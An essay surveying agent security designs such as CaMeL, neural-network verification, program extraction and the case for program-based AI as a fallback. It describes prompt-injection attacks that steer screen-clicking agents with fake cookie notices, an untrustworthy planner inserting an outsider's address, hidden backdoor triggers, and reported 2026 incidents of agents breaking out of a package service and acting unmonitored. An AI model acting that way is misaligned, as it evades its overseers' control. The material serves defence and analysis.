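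Even good rules may permit a harmful action. Foerster and colleagues studied agents that click on a screen. The planner can't see the screen, so it writes a long program, with about 40 branches on average, to cover what might appear. An attacker can't add a branch but can influence which one the agent takes. For example, many plans include a step for closing cookie notices, so an advertisement that looks like a cookie notice can lead the agent to the attacker's website. A policy can check the recipient of an email, but a click at a given point on the screen might log in, delete a file or open an advertisement. The researchers tried two ways of cross-checking what the agent saw, and attacks got past both.

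Agents lose the most performance on open-ended tasks. If a user asks an agent to do whatever her manager's latest email requests, the steps are in the email, which the planner must not read. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, Foerster and colleagues' design retained 57% of the undefended agent's performance when success on any of five attempts counted, and 28% on a single attempt. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, a paper discussed by Willison (2025), describes its designs as deliberately preventing agents from solving arbitrary tasks. That restriction may suit a banking assistant, but it suits a research agent much less, because each experiment may determine what the agent should do next.

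CaMeL also assumes that the user's request is honest and that the planner is trying to carry it out. A planner with other goals could write a harmful step into the program, and labels that track where data came from might not reveal it. CaMeLoT, for example, treats any fixed text in the program as trusted, so a planner could write in an outsider's email address and satisfy a rule that allows only trusted recipients. A list of approved addresses would block that email, and a person reading the plan could notice the address. Explicit limits on actions therefore matter more than data labels when the planner is untrustworthy.

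All these schemes assume that the agent cannot alter the enforcing program or bypass it. An agent with administrator rights on the machine that runs the interpreter could edit the policies. An agent that can run any command could send email without using the tool that the policy covers. Operators can reduce these risks by running the interpreter in a separate compartment on a verified operating system and making it the agent's only connection to the outside. Security then depends heavily on how well that connection is built, as the package service that OpenAI's agents broke through in July 2026 shows.

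### Mostly computer security, with a little program synthesis

Most of CaMeL comes from ordinary computer security. The split between planner and reader follows the old practice of giving each part of a system only the access it needs. Nikolaou and colleagues trace CaMeL's other ideas to 1970s and 1980s research on secure information flow, and to later work on stopping attackers from redirecting a running program. The model checking in CaMeLoT comes from formal verification, as do the Lean proofs for LLMbda.

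CaMeL uses program synthesis to turn a request into a program, but a general-purpose language model does the synthesis. CaMeL's designers chose Python because such models already write it well. The system has nothing like DreamCoder's search or its growing library of routines.

Library learning might still be useful here. Foerster and colleagues had to write common routines, such as dealing with cookie notices and failed clicks, into the planner's instructions by hand. These instructions and a tool for checking what was on the screen together raised the number of tasks completed within three attempts from 11 to 35 out of 60. A system that extracted such routines from successful plans could save some of that work, but nobody has yet shown that it would do better than having a person or a language model write them.

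AI companies have a strong commercial reason to stop outsiders from hijacking their customers' agents, and Google DeepMind built CaMeL to do this. Safety funding has played some part through MATS, which trains AI safety researchers and supported the work on teams of agents. Safety funders could add more by paying for enforcement that still works when the planner is untrustworthy, which CaMeL was not designed to provide.

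## Can a network be verified directly, or its knowledge be rewritten as programs?

A rule that blocks an agent's forbidden actions doesn't make the network that produces those actions any easier to understand. Some researchers therefore try to prove properties of the network itself by reasoning mathematically about its weights. Others want to train a network on a skill, rewrite what it learned as an explicit program, and deploy only the program.

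### What a network verifier proves

A neural-network verifier takes a network, a set of allowed inputs and a claim about the outputs. It tries either to prove the claim for every input in the set or to find a counterexample. The most common claim is local robustness. If x is a picture that the network labels correctly, the claim is that it gives the same label to every picture x′ for which

|x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i

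With ε = 1/255, each value may rise or fall by at most one brightness step, out of the 255 in an ordinary image file. Even a tiny picture with 3,072 values then has more than 10¹⁴⁶⁵ variants, too many to test them all.

The verifier calculates with ranges instead. Take a very small network that receives a number x between −1 and 1, computes a = max(0, x) and b = max(0, −x), and outputs a + b. Suppose the verifier must prove that the output never exceeds 1.5. Both a and b lie between 0 and 1, so adding their ranges shows only that the output is at most 2. This bound is too loose because it ignores that one of them is always 0. The verifier can account for that by splitting the problem into two cases. If x ≤ 0, then a is 0, and if x ≥ 0, then b is 0, so the output is at most 1 in either case. But the number of cases can double with each unit that needs a split, so fifty such units could produce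 2⁵⁰ cases, or about 10¹⁵.

Sloping bounds can reduce the need for splits. Over this range, a ≤ (1 + x)/2 and b ≤ (1 − x)/2. When the verifier adds these bounds, x cancels, giving a + b ≤ 1. The strongest current tools combine such bounds with splitting.

### The largest network in the 2026 competition

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports how 13 verifiers performed on networks of very different sizes. The overall winner was α,β-CROWN, which settled a case by proving the claim or finding a counterexample.

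| Network | Weights | What may vary | Cases the winner settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone controller with a stability certificate | 275 | 6 numbers | 80 of 80 |
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | 30 numbers | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Collision-avoidance advice for aircraft | 13,000 | 5 numbers | 186 of 186 |
| Small image transformers | 68,000–76,000 | All 3,072 values in a picture | 123 of 200 |
| Image generators, each joined to a network that judges its pictures | 500,000–68 million | 5 numbers | 20 of 21 |
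| VGGNet-16, an image classifier | 138 million | From one pixel to the whole picture | 18 of 18 |

VGGNet-16 was the largest network, but the transformers are more relevant to current AI because language models are transformers. Designers had cut the tested transformers down to two or three layers to make verification feasible, and neither labelled more than 63% of ordinary pictures correctly. The comparison with VGGNet-16 is not quite fair, since the transformer test left out the easiest cases and allowed 100 seconds for each, compared with an average of 20 minutes for VGGNet-16. Even so, transformers are harder to verify for their size, because they contain more kinds of calculation that simple bounds approximate poorly.

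The sentence classifier comes closest to a language model's work. It is meant to recognise, for example, when a user is asking whether a chatbot is human. A much larger network first turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and the verifier checks only the small classifier that takes those numbers as input. Each claim covers a box of numbers drawn around several rewordings of one sentence. The winner proved 418 claims and refuted 662. The larger network remains unverified, and a reworded sentence may fall outside the box, so a proved claim doesn't guarantee that the chatbot will recognise the question in every phrasing.

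Direct verification looks most useful for small networks that control machines. Engineers can state the required property in numbers, and the verifier can check it over a whole region of speeds and positions. The drone's certificate is a Lyapunov function, a steadily falling quantity of the kind ARIA hopes networks will find for power grids. In this test, another small network simulates the drone's physics.

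Verifiers also make mistakes. Eight of the 13 tools, including the winner, gave at least one incorrect answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The winner did so once. On the transformers, the tool that finished tenth overall reported proving all 200 claims. Those proofs may be correct, but the competition penalises a false claim of proof only if another tool finds a counterexample, and the test's designers had removed most cases with known counterexamples. Tools don't yet have to produce a proof that a separate checker could confirm, as Lean does, though Ladner and colleagues name this as a long-term goal.

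AI models are already making such tools easier to build. Two people at Stony Brook University built Vibecheck in two months using Claude Code, and it came second with 97% of the winner's score and no incorrect answers in the main track.

### Rounding, and a few billion weights

Hatfield-Dodds argues that the weights of a modern model are "completely intractable to reason about". Even a model he considers very small, with a few billion weights, is more than ten times the size of VGGNet-16. And each claim proved about VGGNet-16 covers only variations of a single picture. No one has yet specified broader claims, such as that a model never gives harmful advice, precisely enough to prove them.

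He also objects that verifiers often treat a computer's numbers as exact, when computers round them. In ordinary computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes out slightly larger than 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3), and different chips may add the same numbers in a different order. Hatfield-Dodds concludes that proofs about exact numbers are irrelevant to the real network. That goes too far when the proven margin is much larger than the rounding error. If a proof shows that the correct label leads by 0.5, and rounding can shift the scores by at most 0.0001, then rounding cannot change the label, though the limit on rounding must also be proved.

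The competition faces this problem in practice. In 2026, its organisers began running every proposed counterexample on one fixed version of the software, and gave full weight only to those that broke the claim exactly. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that a counterexample very close to the boundary could still pass or fail depending on how the network is run.

### How an explanation shortened a proof

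General-purpose verifiers use a network's structure but don't need a description of the learned algorithm that its weights carry out. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out that algorithm. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) asked whether knowing the algorithm makes proofs shorter.

Researchers trained 151 small transformers to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. They measured each network's exact accuracy by running it on all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs, and the average was 99.92%. This method soon becomes impossible for longer lists, because a list of ten numbers has about 10¹⁸ possibilities.

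The researchers then examined the weights. A transformer's attention step sets how much each item in its input counts. In these networks, raising a number by one multiplied its attention by about 3.4, and the networks then copied the numbers in proportion to their attention. For the list 10, 50, 12, 49, the number 50 would get about 77% of the attention and 49 nearly all the rest, so the network would pick 50. The order of the numbers in the list had little effect.

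One proof uses the fact that attention takes a weighted average. If the network outputs 63 for lists containing only 63, 20 and a final 8, and for lists containing only 63, 5 and a final 8, then it also outputs 63 for the list 5, 20, 63, 8. Researchers therefore only have to check lists made up of the largest number, the last number and at most one other. The work grows with the cube of the number of possible values, so the paper calls this proof "cubic".

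Shorter proofs don't go through all these triples. They treat every number well below the largest as if it were the most troublesome one, and replace complicated tables of weights with the simple pattern the researchers found. They set whatever the pattern doesn't explain to its worst possible value.

| Proof | Approximate calculations | Average accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
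| Check lists with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the fuller explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Same, but bound related quantities separately | 2 million | 34.9% |
| Replace one component with a simple pattern and bound the rest crudely | 2 million | 0.0003% |

Running every input takes about four million times as much computation as the cubic proof, whose guarantee is less than five percentage points weaker. Cutting the computation by a further factor of 16 weakens the guarantee by another 25 points. Better explanations did help. Among proofs that relied on the same simple pattern, the guarantees tended to be tighter for networks that fit the pattern more closely.

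The drop from 70.2% to 34.9% has the same cause as the weak bound on a + b. Suppose a proof requires the smallest possible value of y + (3 − y), where y can be anything from 0 to 10. The sum is always 3. If the proof minimises the two terms separately, it uses y = 0 for the first and y = 10 for the second, and gets −7. The researchers addressed this by moving the part that depends on y into one term before minimising.

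They had no such remedy for errors that build up without a visible pattern. The main attention table is the product of several smaller tables, and the simple pattern describes it very well. But when the researchers approximated each smaller table separately and assumed the errors combined in the worst way, the limit on the total error became orders of magnitude larger than the real error, and the guarantee was worthless. The gap could be much larger in deeper networks. If each of ten layers might triple an error, the worst case is almost 60,000 times the original error, even if the layers usually leave it unchanged.

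### Was Compact Proofs a negative result?

Dougherty, who favours verifying the software around AI systems, considers the paper roughly a negative result. He describes it as the last real chance to verify neural networks in time to matter, and thinks that proofs of this kind would require far too many resources for the transformers people actually use.

The figures support his point about how much computation is needed. A language model may have a vocabulary of 100,000 word fragments, and the cube of that is 10¹⁵. The toy networks had one layer and lacked components that almost every language model contains. Gross and colleagues also say their proofs led to no qualitatively new insights about the networks.

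Another limitation is that the proof guarantees only average accuracy over a known set of inputs. The 95.3% bound allows nearly 790,000 wrong answers among the 16.8 million lists, and the proof does not identify them. In safety work, a few rare inputs may be the ones that matter. The method can handle other performance measures, but only if someone can define them formally.

The paper set out to answer a narrower question, whether understanding the network would make proofs shorter, and found that it did. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents the method as a way to grade explanations produced by other means, and cites two later papers that use it. Researchers turn an explanation into a program that calculates a guaranteed minimum accuracy from the network's weights. If the explanation leaves out something important, the guarantee gets weaker or the calculation gets longer. This could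 help expose explanations that merely sound plausible, and it would be useful even if nobody ever applied it to a whole language model.

Gross and colleagues also suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates that assume errors behave typically. That might prevent the build-up of imaginary errors, but it would weaken the protection against attackers, who look for the unusual inputs on which errors do combine badly. Training could also produce a network that behaves badly only on such inputs.

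### Learn with a network, deploy a program

In *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark proposes avoiding the problem by not deploying the most powerful networks. Developers would use them to discover algorithms and knowledge, have them write these up as code with proofs, and deploy only the code. His analogy is that if Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, discovered a new method of flying a rocket to the space station, engineers would ask him to write it as a program and then verify the program, rather than have him pilot the rocket.

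The proposal depends on how much of a network's knowledge can be rewritten as programs. Tegmark notes that cats can't write code, while people can write down a modest fraction of what they know. He conjectures that this fraction grows with intelligence, so that networks close to superintelligence would be very good at analysing and exporting their own knowledge.

Models' rising scores on vericoding fit this conjecture but don't establish it, because the exportable share of a model's knowledge also depends on how much the model knows in total. Suppose an early model can do 100 kinds of task and write verified programs for 20 of them, while a later model can do 1,000 and write verified programs for 150. The amount of exportable knowledge has grown more than sevenfold, but the share has fallen from 20% to 15%. There is no agreed way to count everything a network knows, so the conjecture is hard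 to test directly.

It also needs a stricter definition of a program, because every network is already one in a trivial sense. Someone could print the 138 million weights of VGGNet-16 as constants in a Python file, and even prove that the code multiplies them correctly, without learning how the network recognises a cat. Extraction helps only if the result is simple enough for people to understand, or if someone can specify what it should do and prove that it does.

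Tegmark's proposal conflates two ways of getting a program out of a network. An engineer can translate the calculation that the network already performs, which can reveal something about the network. Or she can ask the network to write a program for the same job, which may be excellent and still use a method quite unlike the network's own. The rocket example is of the second kind, because Bengio's code wouldn't describe how his brain works.

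### Translating what a network has learned

Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, tried the literal kind of translation. The group included Tegmark, and its system, MIPS, turns small recurrent networks into Python programs. A recurrent network reads a list one item at a time and keeps a set of numbers, its hidden state, as a memory of what it has read. MIPS works as follows:

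1. It searches for the smallest network that performs a task perfectly in testing.
2. It rewrites the weights in a simpler form that preserves the network's behaviour.
3. It looks for clusters among the hidden states and tries to match them to whole numbers or to bits, which are either 0 or 1. The network then becomes a table of states and the steps between them.
4. It searches for short formulas that reproduce the table and writes them as a program.

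In a network trained to add binary numbers, the hidden states formed four clusters, which MIPS interpreted as two bits, the current digit of the answer and the carry. The resulting program takes the two input digits and the old carry. It sets the answer digit to 1 if an odd number of these three bits are 1, and the new carry to 1 if at least two are. This is the method children learn for column addition, and the researchers used Dafny to prove that it works for any binary numbers, including ones outside the tests.

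The simplification step makes the programs much easier to read. Without it, the program for adding the last five numbers in a list was full of unexplained constants such as 198 and 483. The simplified program stored the last five numbers and added them.

MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, a language model given example inputs and outputs and three attempts to write a program, solved 30. MIPS solved 13 tasks that GPT-4 Turbo did not, so a network's weights can sometimes yield a program that a language model fails to write. But the comparison dates from January 2024, and language models have since become far better at programming. The researchers also excluded every task that their small networks failed to learn perfectly.

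The failures are better evidence of whether the method could scale. MIPS failed to extract a program that keeps track of the largest number seen so far, although GPT-4 Turbo wrote one. Some networks had hidden states too noisy for MIPS to match to exact whole numbers. Others, such as those trained to find the most frequent number, stored information in continuous quantities, so there was no small table to find. These networks were tiny and scored perfectly on tasks with short, exact solutions, whereas much of what large language models learn probably has no short, exact description. Michaud and colleagues left transformers to future work.

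Another approach copies a network's decisions without examining its weights. In 2018, Osbert Bastani, Yewen Pu and Armando Solar-Lezama introduced one such system, VIPER. It trains a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action, to imitate a network that plays a game or controls a machine. The tree plays, VIPER records what the network would have done in the situations that arise, and it retrains the tree with extra weight on the situations where a wrong move would do the most harm. The researchers could then prove that one tree never loses a simplified version of the video game Pong and that another keeps a pole balanced on a moving cart.

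The trees did as well as the networks they copied on these tasks. But they received the positions and speeds of objects as numbers, so the extraction covered only decisions, not perception. A tree that had to find the ball in a grid of pixels would need to test hundreds or thousands of brightness values, and would probably be as hard to understand as a network.

### Asking for a program that does the same job

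AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, is a better model for the rocket example. Language models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores each version, and the system builds further changes on the best ones. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The previous best general method, based on an algorithm from 1969, needed 49. It also found a short rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres, which the company says recovers an average of 0.7% of its worldwide computing capacity.

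These valuable discoveries came out of the network as code that engineers can read and the data centre can run without a language model. They support the practical side of Tegmark's proposal more strongly than MIPS does, because the tasks were useful and the networks were large.

They are weaker evidence for his conjecture about exporting knowledge. The 48-step method was probably not already stored in the model's weights. The system found it by trying and scoring many programs, so the result depended heavily on the search and the test. AlphaEvolve also works only on tasks that a computer can score automatically, which excludes most advice.

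Someone who deploys only the program doesn't need it to resemble the network's own calculation, but its specification, proof and tests have to justify its use. The resemblance matters a great deal if the network stays in use, because a verified program for approving loans doesn't show that the network that wrote it would approve the same loans, or for the same reasons.

An exact translation has the opposite weakness, because it copies the network's mistakes. If a network has learned to reject every applicant from one town, a faithful program will reject them too. The rule may at least be visible in the code, so a person can remove it.

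### When the program matches only part of the behaviour

A program can agree with a network on nearly every input and still perform much worse. Suppose a bank's network checks a million payments, of which 1,000 are fraudulent, and catches 900 of the frauds. A program that agrees with it on 99.95% of payments disagrees on 500. If those 500 are all frauds that the network caught, the program catches only 400, fewer than half as many as the network.

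Hatfield-Dodds expects this kind of shortfall to persist. He is glad to use explicit software where it does better, but he doubts that it will beat machine learning at what machine learning does best. He argues that there will be a "residual" whose risks safety researchers will still have to deal with.

The bank could send the difficult payments to staff, if it has enough of them. It could accept the extra fraud, though a competitor that kept its network would have an advantage. Or it could let the network decide whenever the program is unsure. That would preserve most of the performance, but the opaque network would make the hardest decisions, and the proof wouldn't cover them.

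A program that only partly matches a network can also mislead researchers about that network. Suppose a network behaves normally except when a rare phrase appears, about once in a million inputs. If researchers compare it with an extracted program on 100,000 random inputs, there is a 90% chance that the phrase never comes up, and the program then omits the hidden behaviour. This helps if the program replaces the network, because the bad behaviour is gone, but it gives researchers false confidence if they keep using the network and rely on the program to describe it.

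Hatfield-Dodds also objects that a trivial loop of code can turn a sufficiently general tool into an agent. The loop queries the tool for the best action, carries it out automatically, and repeats. This objection would apply even if extraction were complete. It has little force against a verified sorting function or a rule for scheduling jobs, since putting those in a loop doesn't make them plan. It has much more force against a verified program that can plan in any domain, as a program would need to do to replace the most capable networks.

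## Is program-based AI worth keeping as a fallback?

Nobody has a program-based system that could replace the most capable neural networks, and few people will pay to develop one while networks dominate. There is still an argument for continuing the work on a small scale. Progress on neural networks might stall, governments might halt it by law, or researchers might conclude that nobody can make neural networks safe. Society might then want another way to build AI, and it would help if some people still understood the program-based approach.

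Organisations lose skills they stop using. In the 2000s, the US agency that maintains nuclear warheads needed more of a material code-named Fogbank, which it had last made in the 1980s. According to a 2009 report by the US Government Accountability Office, the agency had kept few records of the process, and almost all the experienced staff had left. The agency spent tens of millions of dollars on the resulting production problems.

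Program-based AI designs are easy to preserve because researchers have published them. The software needs regular repair as operating systems and programming languages change. Expertise is the hardest to preserve because people keep it only by using it and have to train successors.

### Putting numbers on the option

The option is worth keeping if this quantity is above zero:

P × (R₁ − R₀) × B − C

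P is the chance that society calls on the fallback. R₁ is the chance that the fallback is then ready and good enough if it has been kept up, and R₀ is the same chance without the upkeep. B is the benefit, and C is the total cost of upkeep. R₀ is above zero because researchers could start from scratch when the need arose.

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a funder spends £10 million a year for 20 years, so C is £200 million. Suppose also that there is a 10% chance of a call, the upkeep raises the chance of a usable fallback from 1% to 6%, and the benefit is £100 billion. The option is then worth 0.10 × 0.05 × £100 billion, or £500 million, which is £300 million more than it costs. If the upkeep adds only one percentage point, the option is worth £100 million, which is £100 million less than it costs.

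If the fallback helped to avert a catastrophe, B could be so much larger that even a tiny P would seem to justify the cost. But that would also strengthen the case for every other way of averting the same catastrophe, so it isn't a reason to prefer this one.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic did when they stopped training

In 2026, both companies halted some of their own work for safety reasons, which gives some evidence about P. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a pause after the Hugging Face break-in, and The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* covers another in September. Anthropic paused part of its reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards for its attempts at tasks. In November, it also delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities from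 a huge body of data (Lotz, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, 2026).

| What stopped | For how long | What the company did with the time |
|---|---|---|
| Some of OpenAI's frontier training, after the July break-in | Two weeks, though one large run waited until 28 August | Tightened isolation, network controls and monitoring, and strengthened alignment training |
| Anthropic's higher-risk reinforcement learning, in the summer | Several weeks, and longer for some of it | Built a classifier to detect attempts to escape |
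| OpenAI's reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models, from 20 September | 11 days | Had AI agents attack its defences, fixed the flaws they found and restricted internet access |
| Anthropic's pretraining of its next model, from November | At least six weeks | Moved staff to safety work and strengthened security |

The companies used these pauses to fix how they train and contain neural networks. Neither described moving any work to a different kind of AI. Anthropic came closest to explicit rules in April, when it froze changes to its training environments for about a month. It now requires environments and rewards to follow an agreed specification, which makes training more orderly but still produces a neural network.

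The pauses did reveal a need for better components. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) says that OpenAI found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used compression tool, that could let an attacker run code on other people's systems by sending malicious data. Outside evaluators had also found a way for OpenAI's agents to take hundreds of actions without being monitored. Verified compression libraries and monitors could help with problems like these while the company kept training networks.

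These pauses are weak evidence of what companies would do in a longer halt. A company that expects to resume within weeks has no reason to start a research programme that might take ten years, and both companies' businesses depend on networks. Competition also keeps voluntary pauses short. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as calling six weeks "very substantial" when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Eli Lifland estimates in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) that the pause would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because other research continues.

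Falling back on program-based AI would probably require a halt of several years, and opinions on such a halt differ sharply. Amodei argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, although he says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. Lifland wants an immediate pause, followed by an international deal to slow development for many years. President Trump has said the United States will not be "putting on brakes", as Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*.

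Even a long halt might create little demand for program-based AI, because older networks would be the obvious replacement. After its two-week pause, OpenAI continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), Anthropic's smaller research projects also continued, and OpenAI's leaders have proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people an AI system may become. Networks below such a limit would stay in use. A stall would create even less demand, since the existing networks would still work.

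Program-based AI therefore becomes necessary mainly if people also rule out last year's networks. Suppose the 10% in the example is the chance of a long halt, and there is a one-in-five chance that such a halt covers older networks too. P then falls to 2%, and the option is worth £100 million, half the cost of its upkeep.

### How far program search gets without a large network

Suppose a computer can test a billion programs a second, and each program is a sequence of blocks chosen from 20. It can try every ten-block program in under three hours, but trying every fifteen-block program would take about a thousand years. In the same amount of time, a computer a thousand times faster could search programs only about two blocks longer.

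A guide that reduced the plausible choices at each step from 20 to five would cut the search for fifteen-block programs to about 30 seconds, not counting the guide's running time. A small neural network can serve as the guide instead of a large language model. DreamCoder trains one for each subject, and a law aimed at powerful general-purpose models probably wouldn't cover them. Simple statistics about which blocks tend to follow one another can also do part of the job.

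On some narrow tasks, search without a neural network has done almost as well as a system that uses one. Ellis and colleagues compared DreamCoder with CVC4, a purely symbolic solver, on text-editing puzzles from a 2017 competition. Given the same generous time and hardware limits, DreamCoder solved 84.3% and CVC4 solved 82.4%. Microsoft Excel has included this kind of search since 2013 as Flash Fill, which infers from an example or two how to change "Ada Lovelace" to "A. Lovelace" and applies the change to a whole column.

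Program search does much worse when the right building blocks are hard to guess. The winning program in a 2020 contest searched through combinations of hand-written functions and solved about a fifth of the hidden puzzles. The contest was based on ARC, a set of coloured-grid puzzles meant to test reasoning from few examples. Neural models have since solved far more. Conversation and vision are even harder for program search, because nobody has a short list of building blocks for them.

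Steadily maintaining program-based AI does not guarantee that it will be ready to serve as a fallback. In 1984, Doug Lenat started Cyc, a project to write down common-sense knowledge in formal logic. Over the following decades, his team added tens of millions of facts and rules. Cyc found some paying customers but never came close to the general understanding that Lenat had hoped for.

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson argues that proofs that drones cannot crash would be so valuable that we could easily name examples if they were remotely practical. This argument is weaker where failures harm people other than the customer, but it applies quite well to program-based AI, which would be cheap to run and easy to audit. If program-based AI were nearly good enough for many valuable tasks, companies would probably already be selling it for them.

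Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) claim a much larger benefit in *Provably safe systems*. They argue that building AI to meet proven requirements is the only way to guarantee safe control of AGI, meaning AI at least as capable as people across most mental work. Even if they are right, their plan relies on advanced AI to do the verification, and today that AI is neural. Society could follow the plan while neural networks were available, but could not easily start it after they had been halted.

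This suggests using neural networks now to write verified programs for important tasks. Some of these programs could be extracted from what the networks have learned, as Tegmark proposes. The programs would still run if the networks were halted, but people would need to understand them well enough to maintain them without AI.

### Good enough for chosen tasks

Hatfield-Dodds doubts that explicit software could replace general-purpose AI, because it won't match machine learning where learning is strongest. A fallback wouldn't need to match it, because its users would have lost access to neural networks and would compare it with ordinary software and human labour. For example, if a hospital had relied on a neural assistant to plan nurses' shifts, it would need a program that could find a rota within the rules on rest and staffing, but that program wouldn't also have to answer patients' questions.

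That reply works only if the halt applies to everyone. If rival hospitals or foreign companies could still use networks, the pressure to compete would return. The reply also reduces B, the benefit of the fallback, because B includes only what the fallback adds to software already on sale, and many hospitals could buy a useful shift planner today.

His other objection, that a simple loop turns a general tool into an agent, also applies to a narrow planner, but it is less serious there. Suppose a program plans for a warehouse robot that can only drive, lift and put down. The loop turns the program into an agent, but a manager can read its goal and its complete list of actions. The robot could still stack pallets in front of a fire exit if nobody had made keeping exits clear part of the goal.

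Adding actions makes the loop more dangerous. A planner that can also send messages, spend money and write new programs could combine these actions in far more ways than anyone could review. The fallback is therefore easiest to defend as a set of separate tools for chosen jobs.

Hatfield-Dodds wants formal verification to be part of a portfolio of approaches. He objects to treating verified software as a substitute for other AI safety work, but a small fallback effort need not replace that work.

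### What outlived symbolic AI

Symbolic AI, which represents knowledge as explicit rules and facts, dominated the field for several decades before machine learning displaced it. Some of its methods are now more widely used than ever. A satisfiability solver, for example, looks for true-or-false values that meet a list of conditions. When someone installs software, the conditions might be that package A needs package B and that B cannot run alongside C, so a user who wants A must install B and leave out C. With 300 packages there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations, but modern solvers use each contradiction they find to rule out huge groups of combinations at once.

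Chip designers use such solvers to look for faults before manufacture. In 2022, Neha Rungta of Amazon reported that the company ran a billion queries a day through an extended kind of solver, mainly to check who could access customers' data.

Proof assistants began in the late 1960s with Automath, a language for writing mathematics that a machine could check. Their users were mathematicians and engineers who had proofs to check, including the teams behind seL4 and CompCert. Proof assistants are now also used in vericoding, where neural models generate code along with a proof that it meets a formal specification.

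Planners have a similar history. Researchers at Stanford Research Institute developed STRIPS around 1970 for a robot called Shakey. STRIPS took a starting situation, a goal, and a list of actions with their conditions and effects, and searched for a sequence that reached the goal. In 1999, NASA tested software built around a later planner on its Deep Space 1 probe, and people have since used planners in logistics and video games.

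All of these survived as components. Each solves a problem that somebody else has stated precisely, and none depends on explicit rules producing general intelligence. Expert systems came closer to that ambition and did much worse. Digital Equipment Corporation's XCON, which chose the parts for customers' computer orders, saved the company millions of dollars a year in the 1980s. But it grew to thousands of rules, which engineers had to keep rewriting as the products changed.

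Neural networks are themselves the best precedent for keeping a paradigm alive. They were out of favour in the early 2000s, when CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, began funding a small group around Geoffrey Hinton. In 2012, Hinton and two students won a leading image-recognition contest with an error rate of about 15%, against 26% for the runner-up.

The revival of neural networks is easy to overrate as a precedent, because people remember the neglected paradigm that won and forget the others that small grants kept going. Networks also returned because GPUs and large labelled image datasets had made them better than their rivals. For the program-based fallback to succeed, people would have to adopt it while it is still worse than networks at most things.

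The components had customers, so most would probably have survived without safety funding. A general program-based reasoner has few customers and would depend on that funding, but it is also the part least likely to be ready.

### Which work is still worth paying for

If P is 2% and B is £100 billion, each percentage point of extra readiness is worth £20 million. A £200 million programme would have to add ten points to break even, which the history of Cyc makes hard to believe. An effort costing £1 million a year for 20 years would have to add only one point. These numbers are still made up, but they support funding a few small groups that keep tools working and train successors, rather than any attempt to build a rival to neural AI.

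Those groups should prefer projects that people can use even if the fallback is never needed, such as planners for particular infrastructure and small search systems that write readable controllers. Another puzzle-solving system would be useful mainly on the benchmark it was built for, and a hand-written store of general knowledge would need constant revision.

People cannot keep up with reviewing AI-written code, and library learning may help by shortening it. Suppose a 12-line pattern appears 200 times in a program, so reviewers have 2,400 lines to read. If a library-learning algorithm moves the pattern into a routine and replaces each copy with a one-line call, they have 212. In general, moving a pattern of b lines that occurs n times saves n(b − 1) − b lines. The saving in proof work could be larger, because an engineer can verify the routine once and rely on its specification at every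 call.

Speed is no longer much of an obstacle. Stitch's developers reported that it extracted routines thousands of times faster than DreamCoder's own method. The resulting code is shorter but not always easier to read, especially when the algorithm chooses routines that don't match any familiar idea. *LILO* (Grand et al., 2023) used a language model to name and describe the routines that Stitch found, which also helped the model use them in later programs.

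Real code may not shrink much. *Leroy* (Bellur et al., 2024) adapted Stitch to Python and ran it on a large collection of programs. The programs became about 4% shorter, but the new library of shared routines took up slightly more space than this saved. Human programmers had probably already moved many of the common patterns into routines. AI-written code might contain more repetition for the method to remove.

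A coding model can also tidy up code, but the advantage of library learning is that a simple program can check the result. It puts each routine back in place of its calls and confirms that the code matches the original. A reviewer then knows that shortening the code didn't change what it does, without having to trust the model that wrote it. To find out whether this is worth the effort, researchers could plant faults in AI-written programs and give separate groups of reviewers the original code, a version shortened by library learning, or a version tidied by a coding model. They could then compare how many faults each group found in an hour.

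## What does interpretability research yield in the same world?

Interpretability researchers study opaque neural networks directly, so their subject becomes more important if those networks win, though they may still be unable to explain them. Their work in 2025 and 2026 has given auditors useful clues about what models are doing, but no method that can show a model is free of hidden faults.

### Features, circuits, probes and sparse models

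Each layer of a language model produces a long list of numbers, called an activation, for every token (a word or part of a word). A single number rarely corresponds to a single concept, because the network represents more concepts than it has numbers. It can do this by giving each concept its own pattern across many numbers. A sparse autoencoder, or sparse dictionary, is a second network that learns these patterns, called features, and describes each activation as a sum of a few of them. Suppose the features for "London", "rain" and "umbrella" are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.7, 0.7). The activation (0.7, 0.7) could then represent an umbrella, or a mixture of London and rain. The dictionary is trained to use few features, so it describes the activation as "umbrella", which takes one feature instead of two. This is usually sensible, but it is wrong if the text was about rain in London.

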